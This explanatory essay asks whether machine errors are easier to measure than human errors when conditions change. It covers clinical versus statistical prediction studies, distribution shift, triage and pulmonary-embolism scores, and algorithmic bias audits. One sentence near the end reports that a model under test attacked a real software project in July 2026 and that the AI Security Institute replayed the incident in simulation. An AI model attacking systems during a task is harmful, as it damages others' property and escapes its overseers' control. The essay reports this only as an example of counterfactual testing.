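# Are machine errors more measurable than human errors when conditions change?

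## The argument for deferring to what can be measured

Hospitals, courts, lenders and employers use statistical programs to make or guide decisions about people. A program takes a description of a case, such as a defendant's record or a patient's age and blood pressure, and predicts an outcome, such as whether the defendant will miss the court date or the patient will need intensive care. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) trace the use of statistical models in American criminal justice back to the 1920s. Newer programs learn their rules from large sets of past cases and can take in text, images and speech.

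Doctors, judges and loan officers make the same predictions in their heads. They get some of them wrong, and so do the programs. Much of the debate about which to rely on concerns accuracy. The legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods, in *Robophobia*, puts the question that way: what matters is whether an algorithm outperforms the current method, and pointing to its flaws does not settle that. A second argument concerns knowledge. Suppose a program and a person make equally many mistakes. People can still count the program's mistakes, trace them and correct them, the argument goes, while the person's mistakes stay mostly out of sight. Laid out in steps, it runs:

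1. Testers can quantify a machine's errors.
2. They cannot quantify a person's errors, or can do so much less well.
3. The figure that they obtain in testing holds in use.
4. Relying on a judge with a quantified error is safer than relying on a judge with an unquantified one.

Conclusion: people should defer to the machine, which means letting its answer stand as the decision, without a person's own judgment overriding it.

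A "judge" here is anyone or anything that answers the question, whether a nurse, a magistrate or a piece of software.

In an invented case, a triage program and a nurse in the same emergency department both sort arriving patients into urgent and non-urgent. Last year each misclassified 10% of patients. This year both move to a hospital in another city. Because their error rates were equal, the comparison concerns only the claim about knowledge, not accuracy.

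### Who has made the argument

The best-known advocates each defend some part of this, usually with conditions attached.

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, came closest to the conclusion when he said at a 2018 conference that people and machines can work together, "provided that machines have the last word". In his view, the person should stay on only as a fail-safe for rare emergencies, because people override machines too often. According to Relihan's *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, his reason was noise, the unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Unlike a person, a program gives the same answer when it receives the same problem twice. He gave a triage nurse as one example of a single person whose inconsistency affects an entire organisation.

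Consistency is an advantage, but it is not the same as a known error rate. A program that sent every patient home would have no noise, however often it was wrong. A fixed formula is also more consistent than a large language model, which usually picks its words with some randomness and can answer the same question in two ways. Stuart Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of the theoretical case for algorithms as a cure for bias and noise, but argues that people who use that case need to heed empirical and technical qualifications about both. Kahneman remarked that noise is easier to measure than bias, which is in tension with the premise that human error is hard to count. A hospital can measure noise by giving several nurses the same file and comparing their answers, without knowing which answer is right.

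In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) argues that bias is easier to find and repair in programs than in people. He compares two studies of racial bias that he co-wrote, one of hiring managers who received fictitious résumés and one of a widely used health-care program. Exposing the managers' bias took months of covert work, whereas the program's bias could be exposed by statistical analysis, and its manufacturer could then change the program. In a talk the same year, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019), he explains why. Whoever builds a program must write down what it is to predict, and a tester can then alter one input, run the program again and look at the result. An employer cannot reliably say what would have happened had the name on the résumé been different.

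He attached a demanding condition, that the data used to build and test a program be kept and that a well-funded agency with trained auditors examine them. He wrote that the United States did not have such regulation. He also looked only for differences between groups, rather than for error in general, in a program that health systems were already using on the patients he studied.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, are more guarded still. Algorithms have to be specific in a way that human decisions rarely are, which gives investigators more to examine. With changes to law and regulation, algorithms can therefore "potentially" make discrimination easier to detect, but the researchers warn in the same abstract that algorithms as organisations use them today can increase the risk of it. A year later Ludwig and Mullainathan wrote that it is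 "easier to improve fragile algorithms than fallible decision-makers", but most of their paper describes how badly algorithms had performed in American courts, where some were no more accurate than the judges whose errors they were meant to correct.

None of these authors says that an error rate holds under every change of conditions. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and a co-author of the 2020 paper, comes close to saying the opposite. In a lecture published on the Blog of the APA as *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), he argues that algorithms often predict better than people across large populations. But he says they may miss some things, including local knowledge of what is happening on the ground and shocks such as a pandemic, which is clearly a change of conditions.

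People who move from "easier to audit" to "safer to trust" assume, mostly without saying so, that test figures hold in use. A recent newspaper column by Christopher Mims, *AI Can Make Decisions Better Than People Do*, describes a typical result that invites this inference. Aurora, a maker of driverless trucks, used police reports to simulate real crashes and had its driving software steer through them. Its chief executive said the software would have avoided the collision every time. How far this measured result applies to a truck on the road depends on how closely the simulations match the traffic the truck will meet, which the result doesn't show.

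The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) are sceptical of arguments for giving algorithms decisions about human beings in particular, because they think algorithms change the nature of the decision. If they are right, even a perfect error rate might measure performance on the wrong task. Their objection would stand even if all four premises were true, and it needs different evidence.

### What an error rate belongs to

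"The nurse has a 10% error rate" sounds like a fact about the nurse, as her height would be. It is a fact about three things at once: a judge, a population of cases and a reference standard, which is the source of the answers that count as correct. Written out,

error rate (J, P, R) = the probability that, for a case drawn at random from population P, judge J gives a different answer from reference standard R.

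Change any of the three and the number can change.

An error rate depends on the reference standard, which is the method used to decide the correct answer. A hospital might count a patient as urgent if the patient went to intensive care within a day, or it might ask a panel of senior doctors to read the file afterwards and vote. The two methods will disagree about some patients, so the same nurse can have two error rates on the same patients. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the same choice for photographs of skin lesions. The correct answer may come from a biopsy, or from a doctor who looked at the lesion and called it benign, suspicious or malignant. A program trained on the doctor's labels learns to reproduce the doctor's reading, so a low error rate against those labels shows that the program agrees with doctors, but does not directly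 show how often it finds cancer. Even the biopsy is a proxy for the disease, Castro and colleagues note, though a very good one.

Sometimes the standard can't be applied to part of the population. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that defendant would have come to court. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. It hampers counting the program's errors as much as counting the judge's.

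The population matters just as much. Suppose one patient in five at the old hospital was urgent, and the program missed 30% of the urgent patients and raised a false alarm for 5% of the others. Its overall error rate was 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10%. The nurse was wrong about 10% of the patients in each group, so the nurse's overall rate was also 10%. If half the patients at the new hospital are urgent and both judges' error rates within each group stay the same, the program's overall rate rises to 17.5% while the nurse's stays at 10%. If only one patient in twenty is urgent, the program's rate falls to about 6%, lower than the nurse's.

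Many programs return a probability instead of a yes or no, and researchers then report other figures, such as calibration and ranking accuracy. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated program gives a group of patients a 70% chance of being urgent, about 70% of them turn out to be urgent. Ranking accuracy (AUROC or AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Halving every probability that a calibrated program gives leaves its ranking accuracy unchanged, but the program is no longer calibrated. Like the error rate, both figures depend on the judge, the population and the reference standard.

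### Testable, measured, transferable

The word "measurable" covers three properties that the argument needs to keep separate.

A judge is testable if testers can get its answers whenever they want, on cases they choose. Programs are very testable. A technician can run the triage program overnight on 100,000 stored files, then add ten years to every patient's age and run it again. This requires access, which vendors do not always give. The nurse is testable up to a point. She can work through a stack of written cases, but she will get tired, she will know it is a test, and she cannot forget a file to judge it afresh.

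An error rate is measured only if someone has estimated it against a reference standard, and a system that could be tested may never have been. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, few of the algorithms used in criminal justice are properly evaluated before deployment, and the agencies that buy them cannot tell whether they have been. The error rate of an untested program is as unknown as that of a nurse nobody has assessed, although testing the program would cost less.

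Human errors have been measured. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down in 1977 and 1978 how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Over the next twenty years, their predictions correlated with what happened at only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. That is a poor result for the judges, but it is the kind of measurement that is impossible, or nearly so, according to the second premise. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) sets out a single method for both human and machine decisions and applies it to 2.2 million police stops in New York. It estimates gaps in treatment between equally risky groups, which are not error rates, but no covert experiment was necessary because officers had filled in a form after every stop. A hospital that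 logs its nurse's decisions and her patients' outcomes has the same advantage.

An error estimate transfers if it still holds for the cases met in use. Whether it does depends on both the setting where the judge, a program or a nurse, was tested and the setting where the judge now works. Developers commonly assume that performance on their test data represents performance on new patients, and Castro and colleagues write that this assumption often fails. A systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, cited in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, gives a rough idea of how often. On data from outside the original setting, 81% of the algorithms lost accuracy, and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in ranking accuracy. The 81% includes drops too small to matter to a patient. Drops of 0.1 or more are large enough to matter, because guessing scores 0.5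 and a perfect score is 1, so 0.1 is a fifth of the useful range.

An error rate can be easy to measure and stable but still high. A program can be carefully tested, perform the same from city to city and be wrong 40% of the time, while a nurse whose work nobody has ever checked may be right about almost everyone. Knowing the program's error rate is useful, above all because it can show that the program shouldn't be used.

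### How conditions change

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the cases on which a judge was trained or tested and the cases it now meets. Write x for what the judge can observe about a patient and y for the correct answer. How often each combination of the two occurs can be split up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The vertical bar means "given". The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors moves and which stays put.

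In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but the chance of each outcome given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, the new hospital might be in a town with many pensioners. It would see many more 85-year-olds with chest pain, but an 85-year-old with chest pain would be as likely to be an urgent case as before.

Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(y), while what each outcome looks like, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, far more of the people who arrive with a cough have influenza in January than in June, but influenza causes the same fever and aches in both months. The arithmetic about urgent patients was another example.

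Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the link between inputs and outcomes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a program trained before there was a COVID-19 vaccine to predict deaths from the disease. Once most people have had the vaccine, the program dangerously overestimates the risk. As long as the program has no record of who is vaccinated, this is concept shift, because the same age and the same scan now go with a smaller chance of dying.

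The terms vary between papers. Castro and colleagues speak of prevalence shift where others say label shift, and some authors call any change in the inputs covariate shift, whatever happens to the outcomes. Real changes also tend to combine several kinds of shift. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They trained programs on each year's admissions to predict death in hospital, and tested them on every other year as well. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international list of diagnosis codes, and the researchers linked the move to worse predictions. They found both covariate and concept shift, even though they had first mapped the old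 and new codes onto common headings to soften the change. This could have happened without any change in the patients' illnesses, just in how staff recorded them, and a nurse at the bedside might not have noticed it.

### The first morning at the new hospital

The nurse and the program each arrive with a measured error rate of 10%, based on last year's patients and last year's standard. The premise that human error cannot be measured is therefore false for this nurse. But nobody knows either one's error rate at the new hospital. To apply either 10% figure there, the hospital would have to assume something about what has changed and what has not. The fact that the program is software does not by itself make that assumption better founded for the program than for the nurse.

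One clear advantage of the program is that staff can measure its error rate again with little effort. If the new hospital has kept last year's files, with inputs in a form the program accepts and outcomes that can serve as a reference standard, staff can run the program on 400 of them before it handles any patients. If the true error rate is 10%, a random sample of that size gives an estimate good to about three percentage points either way. The nurse could read the same 400 files, but at three minutes each that would take twenty hours, and it would test her only on paper when part of her skill may lie in looking at the patient. The program's advantage is real only if somebody runs the test, since last year's 10% is no substitute for a new measurement.

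Caution may also favor the nurse. Clinicians sometimes find that their past cases are a poor guide to a new situation, as *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* observes, and they then proceed with caution. Machine-learning systems can be bad at detecting that the context has changed, and keep making confident wrong predictions. How much such caution reduces mistakes is an empirical question, and not every nurse will have it. But if she asks colleagues for second opinions more often in her first month, the error rate from her previous workplace, where she seldom needed to, will not reflect this.

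## What studies of clinical and statistical prediction have shown

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about twenty studies that compared people's predictions with those of formulas. His book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, is about how to combine information once it has been collected. Meehl used the term clinical judgment for cases where a person combines the information in their head, whether that person is a doctor, a parole officer or a loan officer. When a fixed rule combines it, researchers now usually call this mechanical prediction (older names are "statistical" and "actuarial" prediction). People did not clearly outperform the formulas in any of the studies.

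### How the comparisons work

To compare clinical and statistical prediction, a researcher has a person and a formula predict the same set of cases, then scores both against the outcomes. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, restate the two ground rules that mattered most to Meehl. The person and the formula should work from exactly the same data, and chance must not inflate the formula's score. A formula fitted to fifty cases will partly fit chance patterns in them, so it will look more accurate on those cases than on others. The researcher therefore has to score it on cases not used in the fitting, fix its weights beforehand, or use a sample so large that chance patterns have little effect.

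Their opening example, a study of parole in Pennsylvania, departs from the rule about equal data by giving the people more information than the formula. Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers saw 1,035 prisoners, consulted their records, and rated each one's risk of future crime. The parole board reached a final decision in 743 cases. It followed the interviewer in all but one, and granted parole in about 85%. Within a year, roughly a quarter of the parolees had failed, for instance by absconding or committing a new crime. The interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to who failed; the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula with three inputs (type of offence, number of convictions, and violations of prison rules in the last year) reached a correlation of 0.22, although the interviewers could see such background facts too.

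A correlation of 0.22 is still poor, accounting for about 5% of the variation in outcomes. The study also has a selective labels problem, since nobody learned how the prisoners who stayed inside would have behaved. The interviewers may have been good at spotting the worst risks, but if those prisoners were never released, the data would not show it. Dawes and colleagues reject this explanation because, they argue, critics have to invent a new excuse for each study and offer no data for any of them. That is a fair reply to critics who offer many unrelated excuses, but it is weaker here because selective labels are a single problem that also affects studies of bail, lending and university admissions.

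### How large the advantage is

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) is the best-known meta-analysis. In it, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. About half were ties. The reported median hit rates were 73% for the formulas and 68% for the clinicians.

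*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, drawn from 56 years of research. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than the practitioners overall, and 13% more accurate in the strictest sample, which supplied 48 of the 92 effect sizes.

Statistical formulas have a real but modest advantage over clinical judgment, and they tie with it about as often as they beat it. Even when the two tie, the formula can be the better choice because it costs far less than an hour of a psychologist's time.

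A later review of medical diagnosis reached a different result. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, found 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between a rule and doctors who saw the same patients. In 36 of the comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed similar proportions of disease. The rule missed more in eight and less in two, but in both of those two it also sent more healthy patients for further tests.

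In one of the two studies, doctors assessed 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The doctors' estimates would have cleared 67% of the patients, and 3.0% of those cleared had a clot. The PERC rule, a checklist that clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present, cleared 24%, of whom 1.3% had a clot. If needless tests and missed clots count equally as errors, the doctors were wrong about roughly 31% of the patients and the rule about 70%. A hospital mainly concerned with avoiding missed clots might still prefer the rule. Most of the gap comes from the different thresholds for testing, and the researchers themselves set the doctors' threshold, at an estimated risk of 15%. Sanders and colleagues think that differing thresholds explain most of the trade-offs they found.

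The review's evidence is weak in places. The reviewers judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two of four counts. Researchers often worked out the rule's answer afterwards, possibly knowing the diagnosis, which would make the rule look more accurate than it was. Doctors often filled in a structured form first, which may have sharpened their judgment. It is also hard to say how far the review contradicts the older ones, because those mix many professions and mostly report overall accuracy without separating missed cases from false alarms. Dawes and colleagues had already noticed that the exceptions to their conclusion came mainly from medicine. They suggested this was because the doctors in those studies had examined the patients, while the formula used only some of their findings.

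### Why a crude formula is hard to beat

Most of the formulas in this literature are linear. They multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the example of two applicants to graduate school. Applicant A has 750 on the GRE, the standard American entrance test, and a grade average of 3.3. Applicant B has 680 and 3.7. The two scales differ too much for anyone to add the raw numbers sensibly, so the rule first restates each number as a distance from the average. Assume average scores of 650 and 3.5, and standard deviations (the typical spread) of 75 and 0.25. With equal weights:

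A: (750 − 650)/75 + (3.3 − 3.5)/0.25 = 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53

B: (680 − 650)/75 + (3.7 − 3.5)/0.25 = 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20

B ranks higher. The rule uses no data on how earlier students turned out, only someone's decision that both numbers count in an applicant's favour. Dawes calls such a rule improper, meaning that its weights are not the ones that best fit past outcomes, as they would be in a proper linear model such as a regression.

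He tested both regression and equal weights on students at the University of Oregon, adding a measure of how selective each student's college had been, and compared the results with ratings the faculty gave the students a few years later. The regression correlated with those ratings at 0.38 when tested on students left out of the fitting, compared with 0.48 for equal weights and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings.

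That last figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had kept changing its rating scale, so the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.55. The committee had also picked these students, and applicants it rated low never enrolled and never got a faculty rating, which tends to lower its correlation. The evidence for the success of equal weights is stronger, since other researchers have confirmed it by simulation and by algebra. According to Dawes, a regression needs 15 or 20 cases for every input before its fitted weights do better than equal ones.

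A short calculation shows why the exact weights matter so little. Oregon's psychology department later screened applicants by multiplying the grade average by 100 and adding it to the GRE score. With the spreads assumed above, this rule gives the test three times the weight of the grades and reverses the order of the two applicants, 1,080 to 1,050. Across a whole pool of applicants, though, it ranks people much as equal weighting does. The two totals correlate at 0.94 if test scores and grades correlate at 0.3, and at 0.89 even if scores and grades are uncorrelated. Getting the direction of a weight wrong matters far more. If the grades are subtracted instead of added, still with equal weights, the result has zero correlation with the original equal-weight total.

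People are good at choosing which factors to look for and at judging whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal, pathologists scored each biopsy on nine features and then rated its overall severity. The overall rating had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the pathologists' own nine scores modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had identified relevant features but lost the information when they combined them into an overall rating.

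Consistency also explains some of the statistical rules' advantage. Researchers have fitted linear rules to a judge's past predictions, without using the outcomes, and then replaced the judge with the rule. Such a rule captures only how the judge weights the evidence, without the noise. In a study of 29 clinical psychologists who used a personality test to distinguish neurosis from psychosis, 26 were less accurate than the rules fitted to their own predictions. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which loan officers predicting which of 60 firms would go bankrupt were right 74% of the time and their rules 72%. After another researcher rescaled the skewed financial ratios, most of the rules did better than their loan officers.

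### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the most famous objection to formulas. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor who goes to the cinema most Friday nights will go this week. On Friday morning the professor breaks his leg. Anyone who hears about it will rightly change the prediction, but the formula still gives 90% because it doesn't take injuries into account. A "broken leg" now means any rare and decisive fact that lies outside the formula.

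Nobody doubts that such facts exist, but there is disagreement over how well people recognise them. Suppose a formula is right in three out of four ordinary yes-or-no cases. When a person overrules it because of a real broken leg, a wrong answer becomes right. When the broken leg is imaginary, overruling the formula makes a right answer wrong three times in four and a wrong answer right once in four, for an average loss of half a correct answer. The person therefore does worse than the formula when imaginary broken legs outnumber real ones by more than two to one.

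Researchers can split a judge's predictions into a part that a linear rule reproduces, a random part, and a steady remainder. A feel for special cases ought to show up in the remainder, but Dawes and colleagues report that it has consistently been unrelated to accuracy. They add that in the few studies that let people adjust a formula's answer, the adjusted answers were worse than the formula's own.

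They also describe a small deception. The Oregon department planned to turn down applicants below a cut-off on grades and test scores without reading their files. Dawes told his colleagues on the committee that the rule was already in force, then slipped them any applicant below the line who seemed to have a strength that the numbers had missed. They noticed nothing, and rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance. For each one there was somebody above the line with a comparable strength. (The yardstick here was the committee's opinion. Whether the applicants would have done well is unknown.)

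All this assumes that the formula still works about as well as it did in testing. If its accuracy on yes-or-no cases falls from three-quarters to a half, overriding it for an imaginary broken leg does no harm on average, and overriding it for a real one always helps. A new vaccine or a new set of diagnosis codes is also a fact outside the formula, and it affects thousands of cases at once. Studies of formulas in roughly the conditions they were built for therefore give little guidance on how much people should trust their own exceptions just after a change.

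### The people's error rates

These studies are evidence that formulas make fewer mistakes on average. They don't support the premise that human mistakes are harder to count, because researchers had to count them to make the comparison. For example, the 68% next to Grove's 73% is a measured hit rate for clinicians. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* covers 1,032 people on 43 tasks. Their judgments correlated with the truth at 0.42 overall and at 0.22 in psychology. In medicine, according to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, researchers generally measure clinicians under their usual working conditions and compare them with a prediction rule on the same patients.

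The philosophers Bishop and Trout are among the strongest advocates of deferring to formulas. They write that experts should sometimes hand their caseload to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve", because such formulas are often more reliable than the experts. This argument depends on human error rates, so anyone who relies on it cannot also hold that human error is impossible to measure.

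A rate measured in a study may still be a poor guide to how the same people behave at work. In one study in the 2015 review, doctors judged that 62% of patients with an injured ankle needed no X-ray. They probably knew that the study would X-ray everyone, so a wrong guess would hurt nobody. In a randomised trial in France, where the doctors' decisions determined who was X-rayed, emergency doctors using their own judgment X-rayed 99.6% of patients, while those using a rule X-rayed 79%. Sanders and colleagues note that this trial conflicts with the studies they reviewed, in which the same family of rules had seemed less efficient than the doctors.

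Outside research, hardly anyone checks how accurate their predictions were. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists compare their diagnoses with what happened to their clients years later, and whether those who do so have records good enough to guard against hindsight bias. The criticism is fair, but it concerns the profession's habits, which can change.

### Taking a formula somewhere new

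Meehl's ground rules do not cover a change of setting, such as the nurse and the program moving to a different hospital. A researcher can satisfy the rule about chance by fitting a formula to half the files from one clinic in one year and testing it on the other half. The headline figures of the 2000 and 2006 meta-analyses do not separate studies of that kind from studies that tested a formula at a new site or in a later period, so they cannot show how often formulas still outperformed clinicians after such a change.

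All 31 studies in the 2015 review tested a rule on patients who differed in time, place or type from those used to develop it, because Sanders and colleagues made this a condition of inclusion. This is also the review in which rules were rarely better than doctors. The two facts may be connected, though the review differs from the older ones in other ways too.

Six of the review's studies compared doctors with the same rule, the Wells score for pulmonary embolism. The overall error rates below are calculated from each study's figures in the review's tables, with a needless test counted as an error.

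| Setting and year | Patients | Had a clot | Score wrong | Doctors wrong | Clots among those the score cleared | Clots among those doctors cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, 2005 | 2,477 | 6% | 26% | 28% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Emergency, 2009 | 7,940 | 7% | 28% | 30% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Emergency, 2005 | 607 | 10% | 41% | 26% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Nuclear medicine, 2006 | 413 | 18% | 67% | 53% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
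| Inpatients and outpatients, 2000 | 517 | 31% | 55% | 61% | 27.9% | 19.0% |
| Emergency, 2013 | 1,038 | 31% | 33% | 32% | 12.6% | 7.6% |

The score's overall error rate ranges from 26% to 67%. The arithmetic and cut-off were the same everywhere, except that the nuclear medicine study also cleared patients who scored exactly 2, which should have lowered the number of needless tests. Differences in how common clots were do not explain the range by themselves. If nothing else had changed (pure label shift), the score would have caught the same share of clots and cleared the same share of healthy patients at every site. Instead, it caught between 62% and 95% of clots and cleared between 19% and 75% of healthy patients. In the two groups where 31% of patients had a clot, the error rates were 55% and 33%.

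Some of this comes from differences in how the studies followed up patients. Some may come from the score itself, because one of its items is the doctor's opinion on whether another diagnosis is more likely. Patients who reach a nuclear medicine department are there for a scan, so the easy cases have probably already been sent home.

The doctors' error rates vary almost as widely as the score's, from 26% to 61%, but the two ranges are not directly comparable. The researchers used the same score at every site, whereas each site had its own doctors, who knew the local patients, and the researchers did not hold the doctors' cut-off constant. The table shows that a fixed formula's error rate changes from site to site, but it is not evidence that a doctor who moves keeps the same error rate.

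Dawes and colleagues address the worry that conditions change. The extreme form of the objection, they write, is that nobody should replace judgment with a formula unless it has passed a test some time after it was developed. They reply that this overlooks how easily people can modify a formula. They consider it desirable to keep checking, as results come in from actual use, which inputs belong in the formula and how much weight each should have.

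One example comes from 82 American law schools, which predicted students' performance from college grades and an admission test. A statistician fitted separate weights for each school, then moved them part of the way towards the average for all the schools. On new data, these compromise weights generally predicted better than either the average weights or the weights that had best fitted the same school the year before. So even within one school, the previous year's best weights were not the best ones to use, probably in part because they reflected chance features of a single class.

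For someone who suspects that the link between input and outcome has changed at a particular date, they suggest a test. Let D be 0 for cases before the date and 1 for cases after it, and fit

y = a + b·x + c·D + d·(D × x)

to all the cases together. If d is clearly different from zero, the weight on x has changed, which is concept shift in the plainest sense. If only c differs from zero, outcomes have moved up or down by the same amount for everybody.

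Each of these remedies requires outcomes from the new setting. The reply answers the objection that formulas are rigid, but a hospital can't use it to learn the formula's error rate before any outcomes have arrived. Dawes and his co-authors do not claim that the old rate still holds, and their advice to keep checking would make little sense if it did.

### From short formulas to large models

Nearly all the prediction methods in this literature are formulas short enough to fit on an index card. The 2015 review covers 25 rules, of which 16 came from logistic regression and one from a neural network, the family of methods behind today's large models. The neural network was used to detect active tuberculosis in 119 hospital patients. It identified all 11 who had the disease, while doctors identified 7, but it also produced about ten more false alarms than the doctors did. With only 11 cases,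 the difference in detection could be due to chance, and Sanders and colleagues count the result as a tie.

The reasons short formulas do well apply only partly to large models. Equal weights are robust because there are few inputs and a person has checked which way each one points. A large network has millions of weights or more, and no person has set the direction of any of them, so the calculation about Oregon's applicants gives no reason to expect such a network to be robust. Language models are also less consistent than a fixed formula. But the old studies always left people to choose and code the inputs, which people were good at. A model that reads the scan or the doctor's notes does this work itself. If it does this well, it could outperform human judges by far more than five points in a hundred.

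Some recent comparisons have found gaps of that size. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or the program began with a short summary and had to ask for each further finding. Practising generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 20% of the cases they attempted. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model correctly diagnosed 80%, and 85.5% at its most expensive setting.

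As in Meehl's design, both sides were tested on the same cases against the same answer key, but here each side gathered its own data. The doctors worked without the search engines, reference books and colleagues they would normally consult about a difficult case. One language model supplied the findings and another graded the answers, so part of the reference standard was a machine. All 304 patients had a definite and usually rare condition, so the result gives no false-alarm rate for the ordinary patients a triage nurse sees.

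## Tests that can be run on a machine and on a person

Researchers can measure people's error rates, but testing people may still be slower, more expensive or less informative than testing programs. If so, a weaker form of the premise about human error would still hold. The answer depends on which tests exist for people and for programs, and on what each test misses.

### What access to a program allows

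A tester can run a program on a whole archive of files, or on the same file twice. The tester can also change only one fact in a file and see whether the program's answer changes.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, read companies' written accounts of crashes involving automated cars and follow a set of rules to grade each crash as reportable to the police, perhaps reportable, or not reportable. To test the model, Jang applied twelve kinds of edit to 50 of the accounts, each with a known correct effect on the grade. Edits that should raise the grade, such as adding an injury or an airbag deployment, did so in 94% to 100% of cases. Changing the company's name should not affect the grade, but it did in 14% of cases. Across all the edits that the rules told the model to ignore, the grade changed in about 18% of cases.

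Jang needed to know only whether and in which direction a grade should change after the edit, not whether any of these crashes was really reportable. If a grade changes when it should have stayed the same, the model was wrong either before the edit or after it.

The method also works on failures that have already happened. After a model under test attacked a real software project in July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute replayed the incident in simulation with one fact changed to see whether the model would attack again (AISI, 2026).

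With fuller access, a tester can read the program's objective, the quantity its builders set it to predict, but nobody can read a magistrate's. Magistrates can be asked for their reasons, but Mullainathan describes people's explanations of their own behaviour as shifting and made up after the fact. Listeners are also easily satisfied with such explanations. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues in which members of the public read about an expert or an algorithm judging a defendant, a brain scan or a job interview. They felt they understood the expert's process better. Other participants, who first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would make the decision, gave lower ratings of their understanding for both. The drop was larger for the expert, and in some cases the difference between the two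 disappeared. Because the participants were lay people, the experiments don't show how well a head nurse understands the nurses she has trained.

### The résumés and the risk score

The two studies that Mullainathan sets side by side looked for the same fault, racial bias, in people and in a program.

For the study of people, the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand wrote many fictitious résumés and gave half of them, chosen at random, a distinctively black name. They collected job advertisements every day, faxed résumés to employers and set up phone numbers with voicemail to receive the replies. It took months before they had data to analyse. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with black names.

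Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, the study is strong evidence that employers as a group were biased, but it could not show that any particular firm was. Suppose a biased firm calls back 9% of applicants with white names and 6% of equally good applicants with black names, and the researchers send it two résumés of each kind. The firm will call nobody nearly three times in four, and so will an unbiased firm that calls back 7.5% of all applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias by the usual statistical standard, the researchers would have to send this one firm about 1,200 résumés of each kind, and the firm would surely notice. Mullainathan mentions newer research that finds cleverer ways to detect discrimination. A program that screened the same résumés could read all 2,400 in an afternoon.

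The program in the other study helps American health systems decide which patients should get extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that programs of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital, the data behind those scores, and the patients' later health records. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the extra care automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

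The program did not use race as an input. The researchers found the cause in its objective. Its makers had built it to predict patients' medical costs, which they used as a stand-in for need. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5% of scores, for instance, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so any program that predicted cost accurately would have underrated Black patients' need.

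Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, put the general problem in one line:

measured outcome = outcome of interest + measurement error

If the measurement error is larger for one group than for another, a program that predicts the measured outcome perfectly will reproduce that difference in its scores, and more data of the same kind will not correct this.

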